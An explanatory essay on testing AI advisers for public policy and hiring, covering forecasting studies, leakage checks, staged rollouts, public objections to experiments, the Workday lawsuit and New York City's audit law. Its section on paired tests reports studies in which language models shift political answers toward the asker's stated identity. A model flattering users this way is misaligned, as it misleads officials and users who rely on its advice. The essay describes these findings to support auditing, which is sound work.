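An early direct comparison, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), found that GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results of one large behavioral study, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07. This is only one study, but the gap between the two models shows how quickly a test of an old model can become irrelevant.

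The most useful evidence for policy comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026), which tests six models on up to 1,459 effects from 36 papers. Nearly all of the papers report randomized trials, on subjects that include job searches, tutoring and health. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for an employment rate near 50%. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082, or about 4.1 points.

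An error of 2.7 points is small for a forecast but large for a policy, since it is about half the employment gain that GeoMatch, the refugee placement tool, achieved after three years. Some of the error comes from the trials, which measure effects imprecisely. Where Vivalt could estimate this noise, it accounted for about two fifths of GPT-6 Astra's average squared error.

The forecasts also came with ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the models contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Those from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, contained it only 65% of the time, which makes GPT-5.1 a real example of the overconfident adviser. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a ministry could use the ranges to decide which policies most need a trial. It might rank policies by the top of the range instead of the average forecast, much as an exploring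 hiring model adds a bonus for uncertainty. In Vivalt's data, that would replace between 21% and 40% of the policies in the top tenth.

Vivalt compared the models with simple benchmarks, not with experts forecasting the same trials. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems now roughly match the most accurate human forecasters on questions about future events. Forecasting events is a different skill from predicting what a policy would cause.

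Forecasting these trials is probably also easier than giving real advice. Vivalt's models drafted 14,103 questions from the trial descriptions, and only about a tenth passed the matching and quality checks. Forecasts tended to be better for trials with longer descriptions, so they may be worse for a minister's one-paragraph proposal. Few of the reported effects were harmful, so there is little evidence on whether AI can spot a policy that will do harm.

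### Prediction or recall

A model that saw a trial's results during training can appear to predict them by repeating them. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics literature, with weaker results on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. A model that remembered half of the results and got 95% of those right, but only 60% of the others, would also score about 78%. It would be only 60% accurate when a ministry asked it about a new policy.

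The basic safeguard is to use only results that came out after the model's training data ended. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) requires a gap of at least 30 days for some of its tests. But results can leak before a paper appears. Vivalt found results in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and an earlier program report, and excluded every paper with a possible leak. One excluded paper reported a trial of risk scores in child protection, and its author had described findings to the media. When asked to flag any results they could recall, the models flagged some from excluded papers but none from the papers in the main test.

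Vivalt also switched off web search and removed the papers each model had predicted best, in case those forecasts came from memory. The models still beat the benchmark with about half the papers removed, so recall is unlikely to explain most of their success.

A government that runs its own trials has an even better safeguard. It can ask a model with no access to its files to forecast the results while they are still confidential, so the model cannot have learned them from a published paper.

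### Changing only the asker or the wording

An official can also test an AI's advice by asking the same question twice and changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, as auditors do when they change the name on a résumé. These tests don't require outcome data, so officials can use them for national policies as easily as for local ones.

A model's answers to political questions can depend heavily on the asker's stated politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on 500 partisan survey questions. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive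 Democrat. The rise may have been smaller than the fall partly because there was less room for it, but the models also seemed to assume by default that the asker leaned left. When asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, with no identity stated, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

A ministry testing a model for sycophancy should vary the asker's background and stated opinion separately. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, did this with 450 policy dilemmas and 13 models. Models that shifted most in response to a political label tended to shift least in response to an opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved strongly toward the views it associated with a label but slightly away from opinions the user expressed, so a test that used only opinions would have missed its main weakness. AI judges scored the answers and agreed only moderately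 with human ratings, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

The test also needs repeating with each new version. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with randomly assigned political identities and found that Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. Five of the six systems tested kept the same position for every user on climate change and Nazism, so systems seem to adapt most on questions where people disagree about values.

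A question's wording can also change a model's advice. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", in otherwise identical questions. The swap reversed which side the answer favored in 16.9% of question pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed models.

Rewording a statistic can change a model's advice even when the probability stays the same. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that switching between a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and fewer than 1% of cases went from yes to no or the reverse. In a smaller test, putting probabilities into a standard form cut the rate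 of changes from 34% to 7%. The questions concerned personal decisions, such as medical treatment, but this remedy should suit policy advice as well.

Giving a model more facts may not be enough to stop wording from affecting its choices. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) described the same options in terms of lives saved or lives lost and let models read extra information before choosing. The gap between choices under the two wordings usually shrank, but it fell within the study's 10-point limit in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and amount of information.

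An adviser can pass these paired tests by always giving the same answer. When *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had nine models vote on real Swiss referenda, two voted no on 83% to 94% of them, whichever political side proposed them. Paired tests are more informative when the ministry asks for forecasts. If an AI tells a supporter that a subsidy has a 70% chance of meeting its target and tells an opponent 50%, at least one forecast is wrong, regardless of their politics.

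### Rolling out a policy in stages

If a government can't run a trial before it adopts a policy, it can often measure the policy's effect during the rollout. Suppose it plans to introduce the wage subsidy in 40 districts. A lottery picks 20 to start now, and the other 20 start a year later. Before the lottery, the AI forecasts that the subsidy will raise employment by 3 percentage points in its first year, with an 80% range from 1 to 5. Over that year, employment goes from 60% to 64% in the districts that started and from 61% to 63% in those still waiting. The estimated effect is (64 − 60) − (63 − 61) = 2 points, which is within the AI's range but below the 3 points it forecast.

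This calculation, called difference-in-differences, also works without a lottery if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. This assumption is risky when districts choose their own starting dates, because those with fast-growing economies may volunteer first. Vivalt's sample includes two such studies, one on school phone bans and one on limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits.

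The number of districts matters more than the number of people in them. If unrelated local events make employment changes vary between districts with a standard deviation of 3 points, a rollout in 40 districts can reliably detect only effects of about 2.7 points or more. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 70 districts.

The comparison ends when the last districts start. Suppose the subsidy adds 2 points in a district's first year and another 2 in its second. During the second year of the rollout, the early and late districts would both gain 2 points from the subsidy, so comparing their changes that year would make it seem to have no effect. To check the AI's 36-month forecast properly, the government would have to leave some districts waiting for three years.

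A lottery can also test the AI adviser. If the AI and the local officials recommend different job programs for 60 towns, the government can flip a coin in each town to choose which recommendation to follow. The difference in employment between the two groups of towns would show whose recommendations worked better on average, but not how either compares with doing nothing.

### What no method can grade

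If an AI gives a one-off reform, such as a new national pension system, an 80% chance of success and the reform fails, the forecast may still have been reasonable, since one in five reforms given those odds should fail. The ministry can score predictions that can be checked sooner, such as how many people will delay retirement, and test how well the AI predicts the results of smaller trials. Neither check shows that the advice on the reform was right. A national policy can also have effects that no local trial would reveal. For example, a national subsidy might change the country's wages and taxes, which a subsidy in a few towns would hardly affect.

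Better forecasts also can't settle a dispute over goals. Suppose two ministers agree that a subsidy would create 10,000 jobs and cost $500 million, or $50,000 a job. One supports it and the other would rather cut taxes, and no later event can show which of them was right. An AI's recommendation to adopt the subsidy implies that a job is worth at least $50,000, even if that value is unstated. The ministry can ask for the forecast and the assumed value of a job separately, score the forecast when the employment figures arrive, and let the ministers argue about the value.

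## Consent, law and the incentive not to measure

Most employers and agencies never run a random check of their decisions, even though one can cost a small fraction of what they spend on the decisions it tests, so price is evidently not the main obstacle. Managers also worry that people will object to a lottery and that its results will be used in court.

### Do people object to experiments?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, asked 5,873 people in 16 studies to judge imaginary decisions. In one study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions. Some participants read that he prints the precautions on doctors' badges, others that he puts up posters, and others that he assigns patients at random to one method or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5, participants rated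 the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

The gap was smaller when the decision was about recruiting health workers or relieving extreme poverty, and it didn't appear when the decision was about a basic income. People's reasons were inconsistent. Where the researchers analyzed written comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone made that complaint, although those descriptions didn't mention consent either.

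Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that such results can arise even if nobody minds experiments. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30%, but a lottery between the two is a problem for 60%. The poverty scenario fits this explanation, since 24.0% of participants objected to one policy, 10.7% to the other, and 35.0% to the experiment, almost exactly the sum. For seven of the nine scenarios, Dietvorst and his co-authors estimated how people would rate whichever policy they liked less. That policy averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, so the aversion disappeared. They thought the other two scenarios were flawed. In the hospital one, only the experiment involves a director who withholds a potentially life-saving measure from some patients for no stated reason.

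In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), Meyer's team answered that people can object to an experiment even when they approve of both policies in it. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023), Mažar and two colleagues reproduced the original effect but found no general aversion in six modified versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the modified versions changed too much at once to show why the effect went away, and that the effect remained on some measures. The aversion is probably real in some situations, but it seems to depend heavily on what the experiment compares and how it is described.

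Officials may avoid trials because they expect the public to object, whether or not it would. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* surveyed Norwegian government agencies, which had found it easier to launch an uncertain program on a large scale than to phase it in so that researchers could measure its effects. Politicians wanted to be seen acting, and they worried that the public wouldn't accept a lottery.

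One reply to the objectors is that using an untested algorithm is also an experiment, but one without a comparison group. An employer that introduces a new screening AI for every applicant exposes all of them to its unknown errors. If it used the AI for a random half, it would expose fewer people and learn more. Meyer and her co-authors give the example of Pearson, an education company criticized for testing encouraging messages in its teaching software. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so without the trial the company might have given everyone the worse version. Meyer adds in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that the alternative to trials is to rely on the intuitions of whoever is in charge.

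This is a good answer when nobody knows which option is better, but it doesn't justify giving people an option that the organization has strong reason to think is worse. It also doesn't show that consent is unnecessary, since the untested rollout may have needed consent too.

### When a lottery is fair

A lottery is easiest to defend when places are scarce and the candidates are hard to tell apart. Suppose an employer has one job left, and its AI estimates that one applicant has a 61% chance of doing well and another has a 60% chance, with a margin of error of 10 points. If a lottery gives the job to the second applicant, the first loses a job he had no strong claim to. He would have a better complaint if his estimated chance were 90% and the winner's were 20%.

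Some lotteries only add opportunities. The South African lender randomly approved some applicants its officers had already rejected, so those who lost the draw were no worse off than under the usual rules. An employer can do the same by adding interviews for a few randomly chosen rejected applicants without taking any away from the others.

A random check on a benefit claim is fair if it is nearly harmless. A check that delays the payment is not harmless, so the agency can pay first and check afterwards. It can also use records it already holds and compensate people for their time.

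It is unfair to withhold a benefit from someone legally entitled to it, however much the agency might learn. A government shouldn't refuse a disability pension to a random 5% of eligible people to find out how they cope. It can instead randomize something it doesn't owe anyone, such as extra help with the application form, or the order in which districts get a service it can't yet afford to provide everywhere.

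Asking for individual consent respects people's wishes but can bias the results, because those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A recruit who knows she was hired by lottery may also behave differently. A reasonable compromise is for the organization to give public notice that it decides some cases at random, have an independent committee approve the design, and let people appeal.

### Legal limits on testing

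A lottery that gives everyone the same chance of being checked is unlikely to break equal-treatment law, because selection doesn't depend on race, sex or age. Giving members of a small racial minority a higher chance would help analysts measure the error rate for that group, but it is legally riskier, since the agency would be burdening people because of their race. The agency could instead collect data for longer or sample more heavily by region.

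US discrimination law also covers disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before that, the federal employment regulator had never brought its own case against an employer's use of AI. That leaves much of the enforcement to private plaintiffs, who seldom have the data to show disparate impact.

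Data protection law can make outcome data harder to get. In the European Union, an organization may generally use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one it collected them for. The rule allows statistical research with safeguards, but a cautious legal department may still refuse to link job applications to tax records. Stricter rules apply to data on ethnicity and health, which an analyst needs to see whether errors fall more heavily on one group.

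Outside auditors face other obstacles, because many websites' terms forbid fake accounts and a vendor's contract may bar customers from publishing test results. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job websites with fictitious profiles, a US federal court ruled that merely breaking a site's terms isn't a crime under the main computer-fraud law. A company can still close the auditor's account or sue for breach of contract, and a university's lawyers may not want to accept that risk.

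### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its hiring software and got none of them. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

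More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group, and a hearing is scheduled for March 9, 2027. The company denies wrongdoing and says its customers make the hiring decisions. No court has decided whether its tools discriminate.

Both sides in the Workday lawsuit have had to argue from poor evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. But Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. Most applications would have ended in rejection or silence with or without AI, so the similarity is weak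 evidence of the feature's effect. The data the plaintiffs obtained didn't include age, so their expert didn't analyze it. If some employers had switched the feature on for a random half of their vacancies and recorded applicants' ages, the court would have much better evidence.

Workday had tested one of its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused, and the district judge upheld the ruling in June. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were for legal advice, and the company hadn't sent the results to a regulator.

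A company can therefore sometimes keep a bad finding from becoming evidence, but it may have to keep the finding confidential to do so. Workday let only people who needed the tests for legal advice see them. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defense lawyers, advises companies to keep privileged tests separate from those they run for regulators. It also warns that a company that cites a favorable result in its defense may have to reveal the data behind it. An employer that buys the software may never see the tests that would help it most.

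Suppose a holdout costs an employer $100,000 and would lead to hiring improvements worth $300,000. If the results also raise its chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by 5 percentage points, the expected legal cost is $250,000, and running the holdout leaves the employer $50,000 worse off. Rejected applicants might gain a great deal from the improvements, but the employer doesn't receive that gain. Measuring can instead save the employer money if it finds and fixes a problem before anyone sues. Changes in the law can also weaken the incentive not to measure. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims since October 2026.

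### Split data and shared benefits

The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. The judge denied the request because Workday had no right to demand the data from its customers, who own them under its standard contract (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Yet some organizations the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday.

The same division hampers outcome feedback outside court. Only the vendor can inspect or retrain the model, but it doesn't know which recruits did well because the employer holds those records. Most organizations also keep screening recommendations and performance data in separate systems, says Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study of four million applications, in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

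An employer that does pay for a holdout shares the benefit with its rivals. Suppose the $100,000 holdout lets the vendor improve a model that 100 employers use, and the improvement is worth $5,000 to each. The total gain is $500,000, but the employer that paid gets only $5,000. Each employer does best by waiting for another to pay, so perhaps none of them will pay for a holdout.

Public agencies don't compete in this way, but they may still prefer not to publish their mistakes. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) describes a review of New York State agencies by the comptroller, the state's chief auditor. None of the agencies reviewed had regularly audited its AI for accuracy or bias.

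### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has tried to overcome these incentives by making tests compulsory. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,500.

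For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply.

The audits don't measure whether the tool chose the right people, because the auditor doesn't need to know how anyone performed in the job. City rules also let an employer rely on an audit of several employers' combined data, as long as it contributes any data of its own. Combined figures can hide a serious disparity in a particular job, as the pymetrics data showed.

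The state comptroller judged the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the state's auditors found 17 possible violations that the city had missed. The city had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Staff on the city's helpline mishandled 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools, according to Employsome.

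*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* says that the city received only two complaints in two years. This is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the city found violations especially hard to detect when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Inspecting a random sample of employers, whether or not anyone has complained, would show how common violations are.

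### Remedies

One remedy is to protect organizations that test themselves, as American lending law already does. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can send matched testers to its own branches and keep the results out of court, provided it corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection doesn't extend to ordinary loan records. A similar safe harbor for hiring would remove much of employers' fear of testing their tools, and unlike the protection in the Workday case, it would apply only if the employer fixed the problems it found. But applicants whom the tool had already harmed would lose evidence they might need.

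Outside testers need a different kind of safe harbor. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing AI systems in good faith. Because the promise is voluntary, the companies that most need testing can decline to make it.

Regulators can also run the tests themselves. In 2020 the French government named seven large companies after a correspondence audit suggested that they discriminated against applicants with North African names. Some of the companies disputed the method. The US government requires every state to conduct random reviews of food benefits. This avoids part of the incentive problem, because no state can escape a bad result by choosing not to measure.

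Employers can achieve something similar through their contracts. Bana advises them to require vendors to report selection rates for each position and group, and to advance a small random sample of the applicants the tool would reject. Employers could also require vendors to store each score in a form that employers can link to later performance.

Pooling outcome data would spread the cost. If the 100 employers in the earlier example shared the $100,000 cost of the holdout, each would pay $1,000 for an improvement worth $5,000. Pooling also makes small holdouts useful. An employer that hires five rejected applicants learns almost nothing from them, but 100 such employers together have a sample of 500. Success rates could still differ widely between jobs, which the average would not show.

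Lenders already pool some outcomes through credit bureaus, which let a bank see whether someone it turned down later repaid a loan elsewhere. An equivalent for hiring would need strict limits on access, since a shared record of people's job failures could hurt their chances with later employers. The body that holds the data could give employers and vendors only error rates, not individual records.
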